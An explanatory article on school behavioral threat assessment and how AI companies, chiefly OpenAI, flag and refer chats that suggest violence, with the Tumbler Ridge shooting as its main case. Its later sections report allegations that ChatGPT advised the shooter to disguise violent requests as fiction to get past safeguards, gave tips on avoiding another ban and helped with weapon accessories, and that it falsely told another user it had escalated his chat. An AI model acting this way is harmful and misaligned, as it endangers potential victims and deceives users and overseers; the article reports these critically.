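# Behavioral threat assessment and AI systems that flag imminent harm

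## What is behavioral threat assessment, and why compare it with AI systems that read chats?

Behavioral threat assessment is a structured process in which a team judges how serious a threat of violence is and acts to lower the risk. In an American school, the team typically includes an administrator, a counselor or psychologist, and a police officer. The team steps in when a person has made a threat or otherwise alarmed people. It gathers facts about the person's situation and chooses a response, which may be only a conversation. The team's work after its judgment is called threat management, and it can include supporting the person, monitoring them, warning the target and limiting access to weapons. The method began as a way to protect presidents, and almost every public school in the United States now has such a team or something close to it.

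### From assassins to schools

From 1992 to 1997, the US Secret Service ran the Exceptional Case Study Project, a study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The researchers collected court, mental health and social service records on each person and interviewed 24 of them. In *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, a guide for police, Fein and Vossekuil (1998) reported that the 83 fitted no profile. They included men and women aged 16 to 73. Almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for a violent crime. About two-thirds had seemed socially isolated to others, as do many people who never hurt anyone.

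The attackers did have preparation in common. An assassin has to pick a target, find out where the target will be, get a weapon and check the security, and most of the 83 had done several of these things. The idea of an attack grew over weeks, months or even years. These preparations leave traces that an investigator can look for without any theory of what an assassin is like.

After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, the Secret Service and the Department of Education applied the same approach to schools in a study called the Safe School Initiative, published in 2002. Reddy, Borum and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools*, described it while it was under way as the first empirical analysis of all known planned attacks at American schools, from 1974 to 2000. Kristina Anderson Froling, who survived the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, listed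 its main findings at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *K-12 Behavioral Threat Assessment Efficacy and Implementation Evaluation Research* (2024): attackers rarely acted on a sudden impulse, they fitted no accurate or useful profile, and in more than four of five attacks, at least one other person knew of the plan. A second Secret Service study, from 2019, again found no profile of a student attacker, according to Campus Safety's *10 Key Findings from the U.S. Secret Service's Targeted School Violence Report*. The gun-control group Everytown reports that study as finding that someone else had prior knowledge in 77 percent of attacks.

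Schools could not simply copy the Secret Service's approach. In *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)*, Cornell (2019) points out that young people often make threats they do not mean, and that a school, unlike a protective agency, has to keep educating the person who made the threat. Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia therefore developed a school version in 2001. It is now called CSTAG and has become the most studied model. CSTAG teams classify threats as transient or substantive. A transient threat expresses anger or humor without lasting intent to harm, as when a child points two fingers at a classmate and says "I'm gonna kill you" as a joke. A substantive threat shows or may show a continuing intent to harm someone. For example, a girl says she will stab another student, and staff then find a knife in her bag.

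### Making a threat and posing one

That sorting rests on an older distinction, from the Secret Service's work, between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by expressing an intent to harm a target, and poses a threat by doing things that further a plan to harm one. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) observed that some people who make threats end up posing them, many never do, and some people who pose a threat never make one.

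In the assassin study, none of the 43 people who went through with an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Of all 83 subjects, fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. Yet two-thirds of the 83 had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack. Threat assessors call it leakage when someone tells a third party, in speech or writing, that they intend to harm a target. Reddy and colleagues note that a young person who is set on an attack and doesn't want to be stopped has a reason not to threaten the target, but may still talk about it with friends.

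Direct threats are still not safe to ignore. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a prompt response to a threat may have kept some people from becoming attackers, and their sample would not include anyone the police stopped early enough.

The leakage figures have another limit, which matters more for anyone who wants to act on leakage. All these studies started with attackers and looked back, so they show that most attackers revealed something beforehand, not that most people who talk of violence go on to commit it. In schools, the great majority do not. Cornell cites a sample of 844 threat cases from 339 schools in which students tried to carry out only 2.5 percent of the threats. School teams had handled those cases, so the share might have been higher if nobody had stepped in, but it would have had to be many times higher for most threats to lead to an attempt.

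### Profiles, risk scores and zero tolerance

Reddy and colleagues wrote their article largely to argue against the other options schools had after Columbine. The best known was profiling, in which someone compiles the traits of past attackers and checks how closely a student fits them. Most people who fit a profile will never attack anyone, and some attackers do not fit. Sarah Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford in 1975, was a stocky American-born accountant in her mid-forties with a full-time job and a son. The accepted profile at the time was a slightly built, foreign-born, unemployed man between 20 and 40. Profiles also draw attention to the wrong facts. A student's black trench coat may strongly resemble the ones at Columbine, but it is nearly worthless as evidence. Asking friends where to get a gun is much stronger evidence.

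Statistical risk scores are a stronger alternative. These actuarial tools use an equation that combines weighted risk factors to estimate how likely a person is to be violent. The article acknowledges that such equations match or beat expert judgment at many tasks, but argues that nobody had the data to build one for planned school attacks, and that the attacks are too rare for one to work. At the time, a child's odds of dying at school by homicide or suicide were no greater than one in a million over three school years.

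The article raises a related worry about checklists that start from the average risk and adjust it. Suppose a student has just acquired a weapon and has told friends to stay away from the library at nine on Friday morning. If the starting point is close to zero, the article argues, the final estimate will be low whatever the checklist adds, and no principal could reasonably act on it. In principle, evidence this strong should outweigh any starting point, but somebody would first have to measure how much more often future attackers say such things than other students do, and in 2001 nobody had.

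Schools could also buy software, under names such as "expert systems" and "artificial intuition", that applied coded rules to the facts of a case and returned a verdict. Some of it supposedly compared a student with thousands of known cases, but those cannot have been planned school attacks, because there had never been thousands. Reddy and colleagues also worried that staff would set aside their own knowledge of a student and defer to the software. They cited a 1991 experiment in which people who used an expert system were well satisfied with flawed decisions, and only one participant noticed the flaws. Parts of this critique are out of date, because current language models can read the actual words in a case, which those programs could not, and researchers have since studied many more school attacks. But attacks are still rare, and people are still tempted to defer to software.

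Zero tolerance involves no prediction. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) describes it as treating all cases the same, so that a student with a minor violation faces the same strict outcome, usually removal from school, as a student with a major one. For example, a student who jokingly points two fingers like a gun and a student who carries a knife in a backpack would both be suspended.

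Threat assessment works from the facts of the individual case. The team asks whether the person's behavior is moving from an idea toward a plan, and it checks the person's own account against records and what family, friends and teachers say. The threshold for opening a case is deliberately low. That is acceptable only because the aim is to prevent violence and the first responses can be mild. A school that finds a mentor for a harmless student has done little damage. Four of the article's six authors worked for the Secret Service, whose method they were recommending, and they admitted that it too lacked a body of research on school attacks. In 2001 the argument for using it in schools rested mostly on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

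### How far it has spread

Many public schools use behavioral threat assessment. *Percentage of public schools with a threat assessment team*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), reports that 41.6 percent had a team in the 2015–16 school year. NCES later reported 82 percent for 2022–23 and 85 percent for 2023–24, but its later question also counted any other formal group that identifies students who might harm themselves or others. Self-harm is a large part of the teams' work. The education news site K-12 Dive reported that 71 percent of schools with teams had identified a student at possible risk to themselves, and 49 percent had identified a student at possible risk to others.

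Diliberti, Moore and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,746 principals in January 2025 for *The State of Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management in K–12 Public Schools* and found that nearly all schools had threat assessment teams. ASIS International's *The Promise and Peril of How K-12 Schools Approach Behavioral Threat Assessments* gives the survey's figure as 97 percent, including teams that do similar work under another name. A Secret Service researcher told the National Academies workshop that 39 states mandate or strongly encourage threat assessment in schools. The Learning Policy Institute's *Keeping Schools Safe?*, which counts more loosely, reports some form of policy in 45 states and a mandate in 20.

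A school that reports having a team may do very little of what the manuals describe. Diliberti and colleagues found that about half of schools lack formal policies or standard operating procedures for their teams, fewer than half train team members every year, and many combine parts of national models with local practices. Good results from schools that follow CSTAG closely therefore don't show how well threat assessment works in general.

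### The parallel with chats

A person who intends to hurt someone may say so in a chat with an AI chatbot, which is very like leakage. The chat falls somewhere between the friend and the diary in the assassin study, because nobody else may read it unless the company does. An automated system or an employee may raise a flag, meaning a signal that the message or the person needs closer review. The company must then decide, as a school team does, whether the user poses a threat or has only made one, and whether somebody outside should act. The most serious step it can take is a referral, a report to police or another outside body on the company's own initiative. The Secret Service studies all predate today's chatbots, so they don't estimate how often attackers tell a chatbot what they intend.

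The company also starts with different evidence. School teams rely first on an interview with the student, and only 14 percent of principals said their teams look at a student's public social media in every case, according to the trade site Threat Beat's account of the 2025 survey. Written traces supplement the interview, but they may be all a company has. They can still be very useful. Psychiatric News' *Threat Assessment Can Help Prevent School Violence* (2023) reports that psychiatrists on a panel singled out what young people say in conversations, texts and social media as what to pay attention to. A bigger difference is that a school team waits until somebody is worried enough to come forward, while software can scan everyone's messages, including those of the vast majority who worry nobody.

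### How to count the errors

Suppose, for example, that 10 people in a group of 1,000 would commit violence if nobody intervened. The base rate, or how common the predicted event is in the whole group, is 1 percent. Suppose also that a screening test catches 90 percent of the dangerous people (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
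|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 99 harmless people whom the test flags are false positives. The one dangerous person whom it misses is a false negative. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are dangerous, here 9 out of 108, or about 8 percent. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

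So a test that is right nine times out of ten about both dangerous and harmless people is wrong about eleven of every twelve people it flags, mostly because so few of those tested are dangerous. If worried friends and teachers had already narrowed the field, so that 200 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag 180 of them along with 80 harmless people, and its positive predictive value would be 69 percent. Rarity sharply lowers a test's positive predictive value, but the test can keep the same sensitivity and specificity. Reddy and colleagues were therefore not strictly right when they wrote that rarity would keep any equation from being sensitive or specific enough.

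In real cases, nobody can fill in the table with confidence. A false positive is a person who was flagged but would not have committed violence. If a team steps in and no violence follows, nobody can tell from the records whether the student was harmless or the team talked them out of it.

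## How does a threat assessment team decide a case?

A CSTAG team follows a five-step decision tree, and most cases end at the first or second step. School Threat Assessment Consultants' *Forms for the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines*, which teams fill in during a case, gives a rough breakdown from large samples. About 80 percent of cases are transient threats or no threat, 15 percent are serious substantive threats, and 5 percent are very serious ones.

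Staff use the decision tree for concerning behavior when there is still time to ask questions. They can ignore playful banter that worries nobody. If violence looks imminent, for example because a student is on the way to school with a gun, they call 911 and follow the school's crisis plan.

### The five steps

In step 1, the team finds out what happened. A team member usually interviews the student who made the threat, the target and any witnesses, and writes down the exact words. The interviewer asks plain questions, such as "What did you mean when you said or did that?" and "What are you going to do now?" The target gets nearly the same questions, so the team can compare the two accounts. The team then decides whether anyone expressed an intent to harm someone. The target doesn't have to have heard it, and behavior alone can count. In a workshop handout, *Comprehensive School Threat Assessment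 Guidelines*, Cornell tells teams to presume that carrying a weapon is a threat unless the circumstances clearly show otherwise, such as when a student forgot he had a knife in his backpack. If there was no threat, the assessment stops here, though an angry student may still need some attention.

At step 2, the team tries to resolve the threat as transient. It can do this if the student takes the threat back, or gives an explanation or apology that shows that no intent to harm remains, and nothing else the team knows contradicts this. The forms list 18 observations to consider. Six suggest a less serious threat, including that the student admits making the threat and admits having been angry at the target. The other twelve suggest a more serious one, including a specific plan, preparation, repetition, ready access to a gun, and friends who encourage the student.

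A team that cannot resolve a threat treats it as substantive, even without proof of intent. In one of Cornell's workshop examples, a boy sends an email threatening to "blow away the preps" at his school. When staff interview him, he defends the email as free speech. He has been in trouble at school before, and other students are worried. Cornell classifies the threat as substantive because the team cannot easily resolve it, and as very serious because it is a threat to kill. A boy who was merely stubborn, or whose lawyer had told him to keep quiet, could get the same classification.

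In step 3, the team protects the target by warning the target and the target's parents, taking precautions such as closer supervision, looking for a way to settle the conflict, and disciplining the student where appropriate. It also grades the threat by how bad the threatened harm is, not by how likely it is. It grades a threat to hit or fight someone as serious, and a threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon as very serious. Cases graded serious usually end at this step.

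Very serious cases go on to step 4, and the school may suspend the student for a few days in the meantime. A mental health professional interviews the student to look for urgent problems, such as suicidal thoughts, and the reasons for the threat. The interviewer asks about guns even if nobody has mentioned one, and asks the parents whether there is a gun at home and how they can restrict access to it. Students are not promised confidentiality. Police look for weapons and signs of planning. The mental health professional recommends ways to lower the risk but should not declare the student dangerous or safe, because, according to School Threat Assessment Consultants, no one currently knows how to determine that. The team uses the recommendations and the police findings to write a safety plan, which sets the conditions for the student's return.

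In step 5, the team carries out the plan, stays in contact with the student and changes whatever isn't working. At the end of the school year, it records whether the student has made new threats, gotten into fights or received counseling.

### A second team for the hardest cases

In CSTAG, the school's own team handles most cases and can call on a district team when needed. The Salem-Keizer model, now sold as SK Cascade, makes the second team central and draws its members from the whole community. John Van Dreal, a school psychologist in Oregon's Salem-Keizer district, began developing it in 1999, and Washington State has since adopted it.

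The school's team, called Level 1, goes first. DeVerse, Mnati and colleagues (2021) recommend that it meet within 24 to 48 hours of the incident if possible, and within 72 at most, in *School-Based Threat Assessment Fidelity Document*, a guide for Washington's school districts. Before the meeting, staff interview the student, witnesses, parents and teachers. They also review attendance, discipline and, where relevant, police records. The form has changed over the years. The 2025 edition, described in Public Consulting Group's *Salem-Keizer (SK) Cascade Preventive Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management System*, has a triage stage, then 12 questions, then 8 more for complex or potentially dangerous cases.

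The Level 1 team can refer a case to Level 2 if the student's behavior shows extreme aggression, whether reactive (unplanned and emotional) or targeted (planned). The district's lead school psychologist told the National Academies workshop that the Level 2 team may include police, community mental health staff, child welfare workers, juvenile justice staff and someone from the district attorney's office. These people may already know the family, and they can offer help that a school can't. The teams' paperwork also records the source of the information. *Student Threat Assessment Template* (Van Dreal and McCarthy, 2019) separates rumor from leakage and from reports by peers, parents and staff.

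Two training cases in John Van Dreal Consulting's *A Comprehensive System for Preventive Behavioral Threat Assessment & Management* (2022) show that a team can conclude little from a weapon alone. Maya, 15, has brought eight knives to school. They are blunt ornamental pieces from a flea market, and she wanted to show them to friends in her fantasy game club. Her father searches her room and computer and finds no sign of aggressive thinking. Paul, 17, has brought one sharp hunting knife. He has practiced with it for about six months and expects to be ready in three or four weeks to use it on four boys who bully him on his walk home. His mother supports him and says she might buy him a gun.

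Under zero tolerance, both students would face much the same punishment, and Maya's might be worse. Staff learned how the two cases differed by talking to the students, their parents and people who knew them. They then told the four boys' parents about the bullying. It stopped, and the boys apologized in writing. The school still expelled Paul, and he still said he would carry a weapon off campus, but the team had removed his main reason for an attack.

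### Checklists that do not add up to a score

Both models rely on structured professional judgment. Assessors use a checklist of facts to look for, but they decide for themselves how much each fact matters and what to conclude, rather than using a formula as in an actuarial tool. The CSTAG forms include a warning to teams not to add up the items.

The team doesn't just add up warning signs, because a total treats very different facts as interchangeable. A depressed, bullied student with no wish to hurt anyone might tick eight boxes on a checklist, while a student who has a gun and has picked a day might tick only three or four.

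Threat assessors who work with adults use similar guides. The Workplace Assessment of Violence Risk (WAVR-21), by the psychologists Stephen White and Reid Meloy, has 21 items for workplace cases. Some items cover violent motives, fantasies and intentions, skill with weapons and access to them, and preparation for an attack. Others cover things an employer is likely to know about, such as trouble at work, an extreme attachment to the job, and conditions in the organization that make violence more likely. One item covers stabilizing influences, such as a supportive family.

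Meloy also developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, for people who may carry out an ideologically motivated attack. Eight of its items are warning behaviors, which help assessors judge how urgent a case is. They include planning and preparation, a growing fixation on a cause or person, identification with earlier attackers, leakage, and signs that the person sees no alternative to violence. The other ten are longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, reliance on an online community, and rejection by an extremist group. The publisher's page for the tool, MHS's *TRAP-18*, warns users not to count the indicators and says the assessor alone makes the final judgment and is responsible for it.

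That makes the assessor's own biases important. At the National Academies workshop, Meloy singled out two. Confirmation bias is the tendency to avoid information that challenges one's beliefs and to read new information as support for them. A team may believe a boy's explanation because it thinks of him as a good kid, or doubt the same explanation because it already fears him. Availability bias is the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, often something recent or emotional. In the week after a school shooting, a vague threat may look like the start of another shooting. A checklist can make a team look for facts that contradict its first impression, but the team still has to interpret them.

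### Do assessors agree, and are they right?

According to Cornell, raters in the study of 844 threat cases agreed 70 percent of the time on whether a threat was transient or substantive. The kappa was 0.53, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 means raters agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. Disagreement in three of every ten cases is a lot, because the distinction decides whether a school warns the target.

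The classification seems to track danger, since students were 36 times more likely to try to carry out a substantive threat than a transient one. But that ratio rests on only about 21 attempts. It may be too low because schools take protective action after substantive threats, which should prevent some attempts. Teams can also upgrade a case that looks worse than they first thought, and if some of them did so after an attempt, the ratio would be too high. Cornell also has a financial interest in CSTAG, as disclosed in *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works* (2025).

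Tools for assessing the risk of extremist violence have had a more thorough review. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies published up to the end of 2021 on six tools, including TRAP-18 but not WAVR-21. In research settings, raters agreed well, with kappas between 0.76 and 0.93. Only two studies tested agreement among people using a tool in the field, and in one the kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.80.

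Across studies, TRAP-18 ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the outcomes, which is strong, though the results varied a great deal from study to study. In all 20 studies, the outcome was already known when people were assessed, so the studies did not test whether TRAP-18 can predict who will become violent.

Testing a tool only on known attackers makes it look more accurate than it is, partly because the sample contains no harmless people whom the tool could wrongly flag. Suppose that 90 percent of attackers had a strong personal grievance, but so do 60 percent of the harmless people who come to a team's attention. A grievance then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), and a sample of attackers can't reveal this because it provides no estimate of the 60 percent. Some researchers have compared attackers who succeeded with attackers who were stopped. That can show what helps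 an attacker avoid getting caught, but a team needs to know what distinguishes attackers from everyone else.

Hindsight also makes the tool look better. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues note that nearly all the samples came from public information, such as news articles and biographies. After an attack, police and reporters investigate the attacker's life, so a rater can fill in items that a team would have had to leave blank a week earlier. The designers also based their checklists on what past attackers had in common, so it is not very surprising that other past attackers match them. The review concludes that nobody can yet recommend one of these tools over another, but that they are still useful as checklists.

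### One message, four classifications

In an invented case, a 15-year-old named Owen sends a friend the message "I'll make them all pay on Friday" on a Wednesday, and the friend shows it to a school counselor.

The mention of Friday is a bad sign. Cornell tells teams to presume that a threat is substantive if it sounds like a plan, and his example also names a day. But the message doesn't identify "them", and "pay" could refer to a soccer match, a fistfight or a shooting, so the team can't complete even step 1 from the words alone. What it learns next could lead to any of the four classifications.

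| What the team learns | Who supplies it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "They" are a soccer team that beat Owen's last fall, and the rematch is on Friday | Owen, his friend and the coach | Not a threat |
| Classmates shared an embarrassing video of Owen. He wrote the message in a rage, has no plan and offers to apologize | Owen and his friend; school records show no earlier threats | Transient |
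| Owen says he will fight two of those classmates on Friday, and he refuses mediation | Owen and one of the classmates | Serious substantive |
| Owen won't explain the message. He has told another student to stay home on Friday, and his father's pistol is missing | The other student and Owen's father | Very serious substantive |

Owen could tell the soccer story in all four versions. The team can believe it in the first because the coach and the friend confirm it. In the last, the team can't resolve the threat because Owen stays silent, and that is enough to make it substantive. The missing pistol and the warning to another student make it very serious.

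With a gun missing, staff would call the police immediately, before finishing the decision tree. Police would look for the pistol while the school warned the classmates and their parents. A mental health professional would interview Owen and ask whether he was also thinking of killing himself. The safety plan might require his father to lock up every gun in the house, and the school would have to deal with the video. If no attack happened on Friday, the team would still keep meeting with Owen, since he might only have postponed it.

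### What a chat log can supply

If Owen had typed the same sentence to a chatbot, the company would have his exact words, and perhaps a good deal of what he wrote before and after them. It might even have evidence that a school would struggle to get, such as questions about how to get into a locked gun cabinet. But in every row of the table, the team also relied on somebody other than Owen. These are the main inputs to a threat assessment, and how far a chat log can replace them:

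| Input | Can a chat log supply it? |
|---|---|
| Exact words and their context | Yes, for what the person typed, and often more reliably than a witness |
| Interview with the person | Partly. A chatbot can ask what the person meant, but the person can lie or leave |
| Accounts from the target and witnesses | No |
| History of threats, violence and discipline | Partly. It may contain earlier chats, but no school, work or police records |
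| Family's account and willingness to help | No |
| Signs of planning and preparation | Partly. It can contain questions and drafts, but not what the person does offline |
| Access to weapons | Partly. It shows only what the person mentions, and nobody can search the house |
| Mental state and suicide risk | Partly. It shows what the person writes, without a clinician's examination |
| Follow-up | Partly. It continues only if the person keeps using the same account |

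## What do AI companies do when a chat suggests that someone may be harmed?

If Owen had typed his message to a chatbot, someone at the company might have had to decide what to do about it. Much of the public record on such decisions comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had to explain its actions to the Canadian government after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier without telling the police.

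### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure as it stood in April. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with violence and to direct people in distress to local crisis services. Other automated systems check what users write and how they behave for signs of trouble. These include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless and threatening, and reasoning models, which can analyze a long conversation. The company also uses blocklists and compares files with the digital fingerprints of known harmful material.

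When these systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff examine it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. This step is sensible because, as OpenAI explains, software may detect a worrying signal without determining what the person meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the company's rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

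If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In most cases that lead to a ban, OpenAI does not notify anyone other than the user.

The few cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation. Staff assess the risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

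This resembles the structured professional judgment that school teams use, but OpenAI's post does not list the criteria. So outsiders can't compare them with the CSTAG forms or check whether two reviewers would reach the same decision. The procedure also doesn't include an interview, which is the first step for a CSTAG team.

Users can't rely on ChatGPT to tell them whether anyone is reviewing their chats. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had led to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks wanted to report the episode to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag. Adler describes these as false promises.

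OpenAI added part of its monitoring system after an attack in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025, when a soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosive material and the blast injured seven people. *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that an OpenAI investigator looked up the soldier after the police identified him. The investigator found that five days before the attack, the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about phones that don't require personal information. The article also reports that OpenAI later set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that alerts staff when a user seems to be moving toward something more dangerous.

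### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, reports that OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for reporting, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user to the police.

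On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The New York Times (2026). She also killed herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police two days later.

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company already had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it had missed her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She promised to strengthen the system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically review the thresholds at which the automated systems flag content.

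O'Leary wrote that OpenAI made the original decision because it had found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see in June 2025. The company has also cited users' privacy and the distress that a needless police investigation can cause. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that the company had another motive not to report users, since reporting them means handing over evidence of what the chatbot said, which may make the company look bad. But a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that its safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. These two accounts could both be true, and neither establishes why the leaders decided as they did in this case.

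According to Michigan Public (2026), one of the families' lawsuits claims that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If the chats contained a plan, OpenAI's explanation would look weaker. But the phrase may only be the name of a broad category, in which case it reveals little about what she wrote. None of the chats from June 2025 were public when Mother Jones examined the case in April 2026.

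Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Local police already had reasons to worry about Van Rootselaar. In 2023 they went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they took guns from the home and later returned them, though she did not use those guns in the attack. She had also been suicidal, had been hospitalized against her will and had dropped out of school.

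All this makes it less obvious that one more warning would have changed anything. It also makes the missing report more important, because the police could have compared the warning with what they already knew. They knew much of the person's history but had not seen the violent writing that OpenAI's reviewers saw, and the reviewers probably did not know that history. Threat assessment teams exist largely to combine such information. The police would still have had to act on it, and they had previously taken guns away and then returned them.

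OpenAI had already changed its rule when its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter in the town's newspaper in April. Fortune (2026) quotes him as being "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities.

### How the rule for telling the police changed

OpenAI first described its approach in detail in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), two months after the ban. The table compares that version with the company's later account of the June decision and with the versions it published after the shooting.

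| Date | When OpenAI tells the police |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as O’Leary later described it | When it identifies "credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025 | It "may" do so if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| February 2026 | When there is an imminent and credible risk, which can exist even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing |
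| April 2026 | It does so when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, with the same flexibility about target, means and timing |

The new flexibility matters more than the change from saying that OpenAI "may" notify the police to saying that it does. A user who names the target, the weapon and the day has nearly written out a plan, and many dangerous people will never do that in a chat. Owen's message named a day but no target or weapon. O'Leary's wording implies that reviewers had expected these details, although the August post did not list them.

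O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months" earlier to refine the criteria. So the company had begun loosening its rule before the shooting, while the banned account was still in its records. O'Leary didn't mention in the letter any effort to review old bans. A school team that adopted better criteria could reopen its files on students it was still worried about, and OpenAI could in principle do the same with its most serious cases.

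OpenAI also wrote in the letter that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. This concession is important, but it is weak evidence that the new rule works, because the company knew what the user had gone on to do and was writing to a government that was angry about the first decision. A fair test would mix the June chats with violent chats from people who never hurt anyone, and give them to reviewers who didn't know which were which.

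The rule also still includes the word "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense in June 2025. If OpenAI would now report the account, its reviewers must either read the word loosely or treat a possibility of imminent violence as enough. O'Leary's phrase, "potential risk of imminent violence", suggests the second, but OpenAI has not explained how likely the violence has to be.

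CSTAG avoids this problem because its teams would grade an unresolved threat to kill as very serious even without a date. But these teams have many ways to respond short of calling the police, while OpenAI had few in June 2025.

### What the chatbot reportedly told the shooter

In September 2026, Mother Jones published an account of what it described as the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine reported that the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the chatbot gave her tips on avoiding another ban. *How ChatGPT Advised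 the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes it as telling her, "You can still be twisted," and, "Just be clever about it."

A second report followed in November. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarizes its claims that, in the months before the attack, ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. According to a passage from the magazine quoted in *GVPanorama* (Armed with Reason, 2026), she also used ChatGPT to discuss homemade explosives and methods of suicide.

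These reports are still allegations. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the September article does not disclose its sources, and the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026) reports that the journalist was still trying to get answers from OpenAI in late September.

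If the reports are accurate, there was another failure besides the one in June 2025, and it was perhaps worse. Advice on avoiding *another* ban must have come after the first ban, presumably through the second account. OpenAI's systems would then have failed to recognize a user the company had already judged too dangerous to serve, and failed to stop the chatbot from helping her when she asked about weapons.

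The reported advice about fiction would also make a reviewer's job harder. Many harmless people, including novelists and teenagers, write violent stories, and a company that reported them all would mostly report people who pose no threat. A dangerous user can look like one of them by saying the request is for a novel. A violent story is much more alarming if the user learned earlier in the log to call a plan a story, but a reviewer would need to read the earlier conversation to notice. OpenAI's April post acknowledges the general problem that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several.

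On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new restrictions on ChatGPT, which it planned to introduce over the following weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even if the details are easy to find elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. If a user seems to be fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

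Ending a chat is a milder response than a ban or a report, and it doesn't have to wait for an employee. But unlike a school's mild responses, it doesn't put the person in touch with anyone who might help or keep watch.

### Suicide, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has treated suicide differently from violence against others. In an August 2025 post, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It relied instead on the chatbot to direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI admitted in the same post that this could fail in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules. The April 2026 rule on telling the police covers only harm to others.

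School teams don't separate suicide risk from threats to others so sharply, with good reason, because suicidal feelings play a part in many mass shootings. The attackers in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge both killed themselves. OpenAI's approach still allows a referral if a suicidal user also appears to threaten someone else. But if the user writes only about suicide, reviewers may see no sign of a threat to others.

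For teenagers, OpenAI's main alternative to contacting the police is alerting a parent. Parental controls, which the company introduced in September 2025, let a parent link an account to a teenager's but not read the conversations. If the automated system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

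At first, OpenAI mentioned only distress as a reason for alerting parents. Since July 2026, it has also alerted a linked parent when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October, it was still working on alerts for accounts it pauses because a teenager keeps discussing violence.

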